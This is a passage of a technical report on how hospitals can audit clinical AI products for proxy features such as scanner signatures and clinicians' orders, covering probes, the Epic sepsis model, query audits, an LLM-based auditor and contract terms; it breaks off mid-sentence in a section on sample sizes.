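1. Make a heatmap of every test image with each model. The team mainly used Grad-CAM.
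2. Divide the images into regions and rank the regions of each map by average importance.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Calculate how closely the test model's ranking matches the attribute model's, beyond what the baseline explains.

The last step uses a partial correlation. With T for the test model, A for the attribute model and B for the baseline, it is

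r(TA·B) = (r(TA) − r(TB) · r(AB)) / √((1 − r(TB)²)(1 − r(AB)²))

Suppose the test and attribute rankings correlate at 0.8. If both correlate with the baseline at 0.9, the partial correlation controlling for the baseline is −0.05, so the similarity comes from regions that any model for this disease would use. If they instead correlate with the baseline at 0.6 and 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.72, and the test model probably shares something with the sex classifier that the baseline lacks.

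On chest X-rays, the partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. On brain scans, where the team had linked sex to Alzheimer's disease, it was 0.89. As the team weakened the link in the X-ray training data, the partial correlation fell towards zero, as it should.

A further experiment gives weaker support. The team reduced the influence of the regions OSCAR marked and measured accuracy in the worst-performing combination of sex and disease. On chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other. On photographs of faces, where the shortcut was easier to locate, one network improved from 20.8% to 74.8%. The marked regions on the X-rays may therefore not have caused most of the errors.

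A hospital buying a model would have to train the baseline and the attribute model on its own images. Achara and colleagues trained all three of their models on the same dataset, so they did not test this arrangement. The hospital's baseline would differ from the vendor's model in its training patients, preprocessing and probably architecture, and any of these differences could change the ranking. The experiments also used sex as the attribute, not scanner or hospital. A researcher could study the effect of using different datasets by training the test model on one hospital's data and the other two models on another's.

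The amount of data is less of an obstacle, since the brain-scan baseline used only 1,289 scans. Without internal access, the hospital could in principle use occlusion maps instead of Grad-CAM, but mapping 1,000 test images would take about 197,000 queries.

### What a probe can prove

A *probe* is the extra classifier that an auditor trains to test encoding. A simple model shows why it can't test reliance:

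f = 0.2 + 0.6 · d + w · s

Here d is a sign of disease, s is 0 for scanner A and 1 for scanner B, and w is the weight of s in the score. Both d and s are among the model's internal values. Switching from scanner A to scanner B has no effect on the score if w is 0, but raises every score by 0.15 if w is 0.15. A probe can read s perfectly in both cases and gives the same result, because it never uses w.

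Achara and colleagues found that, in one type of network, a probe recovered the patient's sex about as well from the most biased chest X-ray model (AUC 0.92) as from the one trained on balanced data (0.91), although the balanced model did substantially better in its worst-performing group. In the other type, balancing the data reduced the probe's AUC from 0.88 to 0.76, so encoding and reliance sometimes decrease together.

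Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separated the two on purpose. They trained image models with a penalty on how much the output depends on an unwanted feature, and could reduce the dependence while a probe could still read the feature. An auditor with internal access can borrow the idea behind the penalty and measure

ν = ∇h(z) · v

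where v is the direction in the internal values that the probe associates with the scanner, and ν is how fast the score changes in that direction. In the simple model, ν equals w. Real networks are messier. If the scanner and the disease go together in the hospital's own data, v may contain some of the disease as well. A value near zero isn't conclusive either. When Achara and colleagues removed the direction for sex from their biased models, classification performance didn't change, even though the models' errors suggested a reliance on sex.

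A probe's failure to find a feature doesn't prove that the feature is absent. Fel and colleagues found that some methods for erasing a feature hid it from linear probes but left it in the relations between internal values, where a more complex probe could recover it.

They also searched a chest X-ray model automatically for unwanted features, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal values into many separate features. This search could help with proxies that nobody suspects, where heatmaps fail. They then retrained the model, which a buyer can't do, but the search needs only access to the model's internals.

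### Running many probes at once

ShortKit-ML, a free software package, combines more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested the 13 that need only a model's *embeddings*, the lists of internal values it produces for each image. The package counts a shortcut as present when the embeddings still contain information about a trait after accounting for the diagnosis, which this report defines as encoding.

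Three of the 13 methods raised an alarm on every set of artificial data in which the team had planted nothing. In this benchmark, which used 12 of the methods, requiring at least seven to agree removed the false alarms. The team then examined several image networks on two chest X-ray collections:

| Collection | Methods that detected sex, of 13 | Without the three unreliable methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
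| CheXpert | 6 to 8 | 3 to 5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 5 to 6 | 2 to 3 |

Ordinary probes in the OSCAR study recovered sex from chest X-ray models fairly easily, so these modest counts may reflect the methods more than the networks. For age and race, the same methods flagged every network, although the two traits divide patients quite differently. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to the yes/no thresholds, which hide differences in strength. They didn't test scanner or hospital.

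The team recommends the package partly for models that users can only query. That works if the service returns embeddings, but a diagnostic product normally returns a score or a yes/no result.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Many tools that read tissue slides start from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on many slides for general use. A developer then adds a smaller stage for a particular diagnosis. If the foundation model encodes which hospital prepared a slide, every product built on it can use that information.

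*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all the models it evaluated strongly encode the medical centre. Its Robustness Index compares the influence of cancer type with that of medical centre among the 50 images whose embeddings are most similar to a given one. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, meaning that cancer type had more influence. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises the study, reports that a classifier could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the ten models.

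The study also gives evidence that the centre signature encoded in the features can cause errors. Classification errors were not random and could be traced to images of other cancer types from the same centre. If the nearest neighbours of a slide from hospital A are slides of a different cancer from the same hospital, a classifier that relies on similarity will choose the wrong cancer. However, a product's final stage may learn to ignore the signature.

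A later analysis of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, also summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, found that none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to do better (correlation 0.69). Standardising the slide colours and correcting the embeddings for differences between centres did not eliminate the drop in performance. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) instead tries further training on ten models and measures the result with PathoROB, a benchmark of 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 centres.

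A hospital can use such results even if the vendor keeps the product's weights secret. It can ask which foundation model the product uses and, if that model is public, run a probe on its own slides scanned on two devices. The vendor may have changed the model since adopting it, so the result only shows whether it is worth running a paired scanner test on the finished product.

### Is query access enough?

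Casper and colleagues object to relying on queries mainly because an auditor can't try every input, and this objection applies fully to proxies that nobody suspects. They also point out that queries don't let the auditor study a product's components separately, so a filter that rejects or adjusts images can obscure the model behind it. They add that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs for those cases and leave the flaw in place, and that explanations based on queries alone can fail to identify what caused an output.

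One of their arguments for internal access also applies well to clinical models. They imagine an auditor worried that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier could read the user's politics from the chatbot's internal values, that would be stronger evidence against such adaptation than a set of sample conversations. Similarly, a clinical model can't rely on which scanner was used if its internal values contain no information about the scanner. But the pathology models and the photoacoustic networks suggest that auditors will rarely find such information absent.

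Other arguments matter less to a hospital, because many of Casper and colleagues' examples concern hostile inputs, hidden triggers or dangerous abilities that further training could revive. A clinically important proxy affects ordinary patients, and paired queries can measure its effect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that query results reflect how the system would behave in practice, an advantage that heatmaps and probes lack. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, gradient maps also did worse than SHAP, even though SHAP doesn't need the weights and gradient maps do. In one audit of models that read patient records, having the weights added little.

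An auditor who already suspects a particular proxy can test for it just by querying the model. A table of the vendor's training labels by hospital and scanner would often help more than the model's weights in finding proxies the auditor doesn't yet suspect. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have such documents.

The vendor can allow internal tests without handing over its model. Casper and colleagues describe systems in which auditors develop their code on a mock model and the developer then runs it on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, under confidentiality rules like those for financial audits. For a clinical product, the hospital may need to request only the weights of the last layer and the internal values just before that layer for its own test images. With these, the hospital could train a scanner probe and calculate ν itself. Casper and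 colleagues think disclosing a small share of the weights is unlikely to pose a serious security risk, but they warn that some combinations of weights and internal values could help someone reconstruct a model.

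## Models that read patient records

A model that reads patient records takes in entries such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs, and returns a risk, for example of death or of sepsis. No scanner leaves its texture in these data, but many entries show what staff did as well as how ill the patient was. A doctor who suspects sepsis often orders a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. A model can learn to raise the risk as soon as the order appears, before the laboratory has measured anything. Other entries can also reveal what staff think:

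| Entry | What a model can infer from it | A change that would mislead the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate order | A doctor suspects sepsis | The hospital starts testing every emergency patient |
| Blood test at 4 am | The patient is staying in hospital, or somebody is worried | The hospital moves its routine morning blood tests |
| Bed in intensive care | Staff consider the patient very ill | Intensive care is full, and very ill patients stay on ordinary wards |
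| Antibiotics | Staff are already treating an infection | Doctors start prescribing antibiotics to fewer patients |

As with the chest drain, whether such an entry counts as a proxy depends on the product's purpose. A forecast of how many beds a hospital will need next week can reasonably use doctors' orders. A sepsis alarm should warn staff before they suspect sepsis, so an alarm that depends on their orders comes too late.

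### What the timing of a test reveals

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well laboratory test orders predict whether a patient will be alive three years later. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals within one year. For 233 of the 272 kinds of test they studied, the mere presence of an order helped to predict survival, even after accounting for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, patients with an order were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included routine check-up tests such as cholesterol, patients with an order were more likely to survive.

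The team then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. In 118 of these (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result did. The white blood cell count, which rises in many infections, shows how this can happen:

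| When staff did the test | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | High | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous test | Low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous test | High | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal count at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm, because doctors rarely see healthy people in the middle of the night. Early-morning tests come more often from people staying in hospital, and accounting for this explained only part of the link between the hour of the test and survival.

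The time of a blood test can mean different things in different hospitals. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals routinely take blood early in the morning so that doctors have the results for their ward rounds, and that a test outside those hours is more likely to mean that a patient has worrying symptoms. If one hospital takes its routine samples at 4 am and another at 6 am, a model that learned the first hospital's schedule may misjudge patients at the second.

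The Boston data are 20 years old, and they show only that timing has utility in G-AUDIT's sense, not whether any particular product relies on it.

Leaving order times out of the inputs doesn't solve the problem alone, because a missing result still suggests that nobody ordered the test. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a prediction model that used a second model, trained to fill in missing laboratory values. The paper reports that the prediction model still had partial access to the pattern of measurements, and it includes control analyses of how much this pattern contributed. A buyer can ask any vendor for similar analyses.

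The amount of data in a record is also a clue to how sick the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Severely ill patients (class 4 on a standard scale of physical status) had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1), and medication orders on almost seven times as many. A hospital that keeps only records with a lot of data for its test set will therefore test the product on sicker people than it usually treats.

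### The Epic sepsis model

Outside researchers have audited the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic, which sells health record software to hospitals, released the model within that software in 2018. The model gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Version 1 is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk.

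*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The AUC was 0.63, well below the figures Epic had reported. The score reached the alert threshold of 6 in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

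Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning that should come before live use. It also said that their low threshold suited a rapid response team, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It described the 183 patients as people staff might otherwise have missed.

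The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, and a higher threshold would have missed at least as many cases. The 183 patients could have benefited if staff had acted on the alerts, but the hospital would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each of them. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis isn't wrong but identifies sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise.

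Other outside tests of version 1 produced AUCs of up to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Case mix may explain this, since sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

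### Counting only the scores before treatment

Staff often begin to treat sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria for it. A model's predictions from before the official onset can therefore score well because the model is picking up the treatment. To account for this, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how well version 1 performed before staff showed any suspicion of sepsis. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs of suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one such order before the patient met the criteria.

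For each stay, the team discarded all scores after a cut-off time and kept the highest of the rest. They tried three cut-offs:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

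Before the first order, the model did no better than chance. When the team used only one type of order as the cut-off, blood cultures lowered the AUC most, to 0.53, and fluids barely lowered it, to 0.61. In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said she suspected that some of the data behind the score may encode clinicians' belief that the patient has sepsis.

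The model's use of orders probably explains only part of the drop in AUC. Early in a stay, the patient may be less ill and the record contains less information. The median number of clinical orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To allow for this, the team built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so the difference of 0.06 is a better estimate of how much the orders contributed to the drop. This estimate is still rough, because the two models differ in other ways.

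Keeping only the highest score may also have lowered the AUC. The median patient with sepsis met the criteria after 5 hours, enough time for about 15 scores. The median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours, long enough for about 258 scores, and so had many more chances to reach a high score.

The list of inputs is more direct evidence of reliance. Version 1 is a logistic regression that uses antibiotics as a predictor, and in such a model any input with a nonzero weight affects the score regardless of the rest of the record. So the score can change when a doctor prescribes antibiotics, even if the patient's condition stays the same.

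A score with an AUC of 0.47 before the first order is no better than chance, so it can't help staff recognise sepsis sooner. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published results from live use showing 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes earlier. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no gain in the time to antibiotics. Epic's figures could be right even if the score only reflects what a doctor already suspects, because an alert may prompt a nurse or pharmacist to act faster. In that case, a simple rule that sends an alert after a blood culture order might work just as well.

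For this kind of audit, the hospital needs only the times of the scores, the orders and the onset of sepsis. It doesn't need to alter any records or have access to the model's internals.

### What version 2 changed

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which adds up the results of many small decision trees and which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it in this way:

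| Health system | AUC before the sepsis criteria | AUC before the first order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Leaving out every score after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the new version's performance doesn't depend mainly on detecting these orders. Version 1, which kept running in the background, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria.

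The team writes that one possible reason for version 1's poor results is its use of antibiotics as an input, and that version 2 addressed earlier concerns about the method. They don't say whether version 2 still uses antibiotics, so a buyer should ask Epic for its list of inputs.

Version 2 still depends on the care process in one respect. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no complete blood count is available, because these scores vary too much. The study therefore left out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system. How soon a blood count arrives depends on staffing and the laboratory as well as on the patient. The study's definition of sepsis also required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so untreated sepsis would not count as a missed case.

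Most alerts were still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't rely on another's. The findings on version 1 remain relevant because more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025.

### Changing one field at a time

An auditor can isolate the effect of a single entry by changing one field in a patient record, submitting both versions to the model and comparing the predicted risks. This paired test is called a *query audit*. Comparing time periods can't isolate the effect of a single entry. Editing a table, unlike editing an X-ray, leaves no visual traces that could affect the output.

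Auditors often measure the change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. A rise of 1.0 in log-odds increases a predicted risk of 5% to 12.5%, and one of 50% to 73%. In a simple logistic regression, each input has a constant effect on the log-odds, so an auditor can recover the weights of 25 inputs with 26 queries, one for a starting record and one for each changed input. This works only if the product returns exact risks. In tree models and neural networks, the effect of an order may depend on the rest of the record, so the auditor should make the same change in several hundred real records.

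Changing one field in a patient record can make the record impossible. The stroke data in Liu and Yang (2026), *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, contain one field for whether the patient had a CT scan and another for whether the scan showed an infarct, an area of dead tissue. If an auditor changes the first field to "no" and leaves the second at "yes", the record describes an infarct on a scan the patient never had. The model's training data included no such patient, so its answer may only reflect its fragility on unfamiliar records.

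When an auditor edits a patient record, related fields have to change together. To test the effect of a lactate order, the auditor can add the order with a normal result. A normal result is mildly reassuring, so a sound sepsis model should leave the risk unchanged or lower it slightly. If the risk rises from 8% to 14%, the model is probably responding to the order. A program can reject edited records that break obvious rules, such as a result that arrives before its order, and a clinician can check a sample of the rest.

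A product inside a live record system is harder to query. The software may calculate some inputs itself, such as the number of tests in the past day, and a hospital shouldn't add invented patients to its live records. The hospital needs a test copy of the system where it can edit every entry.

If the product reads doctors' notes, the auditor can change a word or phrase, for example by deleting "blood cultures sent", and leave the rest of the note unchanged. A language model's output may also change with harmless differences in wording, so the auditor should reword another sentence without changing its meaning and measure how much the output changes.

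### Fitting a surrogate model

To get an overview of the whole model, an auditor can submit thousands of records and fit a *surrogate*, a simpler model g that imitates the product's answers. This requires no diagnoses, because the surrogate predicts the product's output and not the disease. The usual measure of its accuracy is

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the product's average output. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every answer. If the surrogate is a weighted sum of the inputs, the auditor can read off the weight of an antibiotic order directly.

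A surrogate with a high R² can still miss a proxy that affects few patients. Suppose the product's log-odds have a variance of 2, and a clinical order that appears in 2% of records raises them by 1.0. If the order is unrelated to the other inputs, it contributes 0.02 · 0.98 · 1.0² ≈ 0.02 to the variance, or 1% of the total. A surrogate that ignores the order could therefore have an R² of 0.99. Changing only the order field in the product's input and comparing the outputs would reveal the effect.

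### A language model as the auditor

Liu and Yang tested whether a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could do this work on its own. They used 25 inputs per patient from the public records of the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. They trained four types of model to predict each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. The types were logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, a small neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few combinations of inputs.

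These eight clean models had AUCs of about 0.79. The researchers then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy, which brought the total to 32 models:

| Planted flaw | Example | Runs in which Astra found it | Models in which a script found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for one group | Log-odds lowered by 1.0 for women with hemianopia, the loss of half the visual field | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
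| Effect of a risk factor reversed | Drowsiness lowers the risk | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Sudden step in risk | Log-odds raised by 1.0 once more than 24 hours have passed since the stroke | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

These are large flaws. Lowering the log-odds by 1.0 turns a risk of 30% into 14%.

Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions. It could only write code that submitted invented records and read the model's log-odds, so it saw no patient data. The researchers described the three kinds of problem in the prompt but didn't mention that anyone had planted flaws. They had fixed the rules for judging the answers before the first run, and a program applied those rules. A typical run took 16 minutes.

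Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). Its three runs on the same model always agreed, so the 95% interval, 80% to 99%, is based on 24 models rather than 72 runs. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. The script, which the researchers wrote for this purpose, found all 24. They knew which kinds of flaw it had to find and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas Astra had to produce its own list. A hospital with a specific suspicion may therefore do just as well with a script.

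Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model. These had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for surrogates that the researchers fitted themselves. But Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, too many for a clinician to take in at a glance, compared with 42 for the researchers' surrogates.

Astra reported many other problems as well. The program could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 655 of them (60%) failed the preset check, which for groups and steps required an effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. The researchers later sorted the failures:

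| Reports that failed the check | Number |
|---|---|
| Real on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 |
| True for at least 5% of patients | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Most of the failed reports thus described something real, while 15% of all checkable reports had no apparent basis in the model. A buyer who read only the first problem on Astra's list would have found the planted flaw in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But Astra also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and the first one passed the check in only 6 of those. Liu and Yang recommend having a program check every report against the model before a person reads it.

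Astra also picked out 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs. Many of the others were probably noise that the models had learned from a limited number of patients. An odd dependence in a commercial product may also come from such noise rather than from a proxy.

In this study, access to the weights barely improved the surrogates for the two clean neural networks. Their average R² was 0.951 when Astra could read the weights and 0.947 when it could only query the model. These networks were much smaller than an image model, with at most two hidden layers of 8 to 32 units each. Neither contained a planted flaw, so the comparison can't show whether reading the weights would have helped to find one.

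This preprint tested one language model on one dataset, which may have been in Astra's training data. The prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, and none of them was an acquisition artefact or a proxy for a doctor's suspicion. The researchers added each flaw to the model's output with a formula, whereas a model that learns a proxy from data may spread its effect over several related inputs, such as an order, its time and the ward. For a test closer to the Epic case, researchers could train sepsis models on records in which treatment often precedes the label, and check whether the auditor reports that the models rely on treatment.

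## Planning a local audit and acting on the result

A hospital can't test a new product for every possible proxy feature, so it has to decide which ones to examine and in what order. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for this, adapted from a framework that Raji and colleagues wrote for companies auditing their own AI. It separates the tasks of developers, who can change the model, from those of users, who can't.

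The procedure doesn't depend on the vendor's training data. Liu and colleagues consider access to that data a low priority, because a model's errors in training often have little to do with its errors in use. Instead, they ask developers for a datasheet describing the data. They think a buyer can get most of the benefit of internal access by submitting new cases and reading the outputs.

They also count a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it through a flawed process, because such a process carries a high risk of future errors. By that standard, a hospital should act if it is proven that the model relies on the scanner, even if the product's local accuracy is good.

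### What hospital guidance asks for

Liu and colleagues ask for tests of acquisition artefacts. They tell auditors to compare the model's results across scanners and between images with and without traces of care, such as chest drains and surgical ink, and to alter the inputs if possible.

More recent guidance for hospitals is broader. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published joint guidance in September 2025. CHAI (2025) presents it as a basis for hospitals' internal governance, and Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe it as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. A table in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a *JAMA* commentary, summarises its recommendations on risk and bias: request the vendor's bias data and model cards, test on local data, and audit regularly for bias.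 The table's entry on risk and bias has no separate item for scanners or other acquisition artefacts.

In May 2026, CHAI (2026) released governance playbooks covering eight areas, including risk assessment and managing outside suppliers. The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification, and Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announces the first certificate for a health network. The certification covers areas including bias reduction and monitoring AI performance but doesn't validate individual products, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*. A certified hospital may therefore have good procedures and still use a product that relies on the scanner as a proxy.

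The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) tells hospitals to test a model on local data and look for performance below the vendor's figures. A single overall AUC would satisfy this instruction, but it may hide a large difference in performance between scanners. To audit for proxy features, a hospital must also compare groups defined by scanner, software version and the relevant traces of care.

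### Terms to secure before purchase

The hospital has most influence over the contract before it signs. For a proxy audit, the contract should provide:

- the raw score for each case, as well as the positive or negative call
- a frozen version of the product for the length of the audit
- a test environment, separate from live patient records, that accepts stored files
- written permission to submit altered inputs, use outside auditors and publish the results
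- notice of every update, with time to test it

The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers sample contract wording for some of these terms. It requires the vendor to give 30 days' notice of an update and install it in the hospital's test environment first. The hospital may delay or reject the update, and the vendor must help restore the old version if performance gets worse. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* also recommends access to performance data and a right to approve significant changes to the algorithm.

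Permission to test needs its own clause because a standard licence may restrict it. DeepHealth's *End User License Agreement* (2026), which covers software for breast, lung, prostate and brain imaging, contains several terms that could obstruct an audit:

| Term in the licence | Possible effect on an audit |
|---|---|
| The customer may use the software only as the documentation describes | Altered images may fall outside the permitted use |
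| Contractors and affiliates may not have access | An outside auditor can't run the product |
| The customer may not use the software for competitive analysis or to DeepHealth's commercial disadvantage | A comparison with a rival product may breach the licence |
| Training a model on the outputs requires written approval | The hospital may need approval to fit a surrogate |
| DeepHealth must review research results before the customer disseminates them | The review may delay publication |

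The last term requires a review but doesn't expressly let DeepHealth block publication. Cercare Medical's stricter terms for Cercare Perfusion (2021) forbid customers to disclose the product to third parties, "including via scientific publications", without written permission. The restrictions listed in Lunit's *Vendor Master License and Services Agreement* (2026) include no express ban on testing or publishing. Three licences are too few to establish how common such terms are, but they vary enough that a buyer has to read their own.

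A hospital can also accidentally limit its own right to share audit results. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample confidentiality clause includes "performance benchmarks" among the information that each party must keep secret. A vendor could argue that this covers the hospital's own audit. A hospital that uses the clause should add that it owns its test results and may publish them. The Council's guide does state that a contract must not limit anyone's duty to report safety events to regulators.

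DeepHealth and Lunit both promise that their software will perform materially as the documentation describes. That promise is more useful to a hospital if the documentation gives the expected sensitivity and specificity for the hospital's scanner model, so the hospital should ask for those figures in writing.

Small providers may not get such terms. A CHAI presentation for community health centres, published by CHCANYS, lists limited power to negotiate vendor contracts among the centres' difficulties. Several clinics could negotiate together and share one audit, provided the licence lets them exchange results.

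### The audit in order

1. **List the suspects.** Staff who know the equipment and the clinical routine write down what might mislead the product, using the vendor's documents and the hospital's own data. They rank each suspect by how much harm it could do and how often it would occur.
2. **Run the product silently.** The hospital tests stored cases with known diagnoses, then runs the product on current patients without showing anyone the output.
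3. **Split and match the results.** The auditor compares scores, positive calls and errors by scanner, site and the other suspects, and matches patients where the groups differ.
4. **Make paired tests.** The hospital records, reprocesses or edits cases to test the few suspects that still look serious.
5. **Decide.** The hospital applies limits that it wrote down before it saw any results.

Liu and colleagues recommend failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering, for the ranking. In their hip fracture example, the auditor scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and frequency ranged from at most once in six months (1) to several times a day (4). Suppose a breast unit multiplies severity by frequency. Extra false alarms after a scanner upgrade might score 2 · 3 = 6, and missed cancers on a mobile scanner 4 · 2 = 8, so the unit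 would investigate the mobile scanner first. The scores are only for setting priorities, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of safety.

Plotting the images can suggest further possible proxies. Liu and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to brain scans from four sites. Before they standardised the images, the largest differences were between sites. A hospital can make the same plot for its own scanners without diagnoses or access to the product. If the images separate clearly by scanner, then the scanner can be detected from the image, but this doesn't show that the product relies on it.

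*Evaluation and Monitoring*, a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, recommends testing the product both on stored cases and in a silent run. It stresses that the stored cases must come from the hospital's own records, even if the vendor has tested the product at similar institutions. Diagnoses for stored cases are available immediately, while a silent run tests the product with the current scanner software and with information arriving in its real order. The hospital should use the vendor's preset threshold in both tests. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), a *Lancet Digital Health* editorial, points out that the hip fracture audit found a fall in sensitivity at the preset threshold.

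The comparison should include a review of individual errors, because the original list of suspected features may omit an important one. In the hip fracture audit, abnormal bones and joints appeared unusually often among the errors. To calculate the error rate for these cases, the auditors labelled every one in the dataset, including those the model had classified correctly. The rate was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

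### How many cases the audit needs

A breast screening unit with 7 cancers per 1,000 screens needs about 14,300 screens to collect 100 cancers. If the product detects 90 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity still runs from 83% to 94%.

Comparing two scanners takes even more cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, each scanner needs roughly

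n = 7.84 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the recall rate is 5% on one scanner and 10% on the other, the formula gives a sample size of about 430 women per scanner. If the sensitivity is 90% on one and 80% on the other, it gives about 196 cancers per scanner, or 28,000 screens, so a problem would show up in the recall rate first. The formula assumes that the two scanners serve similar women. A hospital can shorten the wait by adding stored cancer cases, as long as it knows which scanner and software produced them.

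Paired tests need fewer cases, but it is easy to read too much into a small test that finds no changes. Suppose a hospital tests 100 pairs and the model's positive or negative call stays the same within every pair. If the true rate of change is p, the chance of seeing no changes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, 600 of 20,000 patients a year would have a changed result. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the hospital needs about 300 pairs without a change.

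Comparing raw scores reveals smaller shifts than counting threshold crossings in the same pairs. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, then 100 pairs measure the average shift to within about 0.01. The hospital could therefore detect a shift of 0.03 even if no case crossed the threshold.

Testing many suspects creates the opposite problem. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

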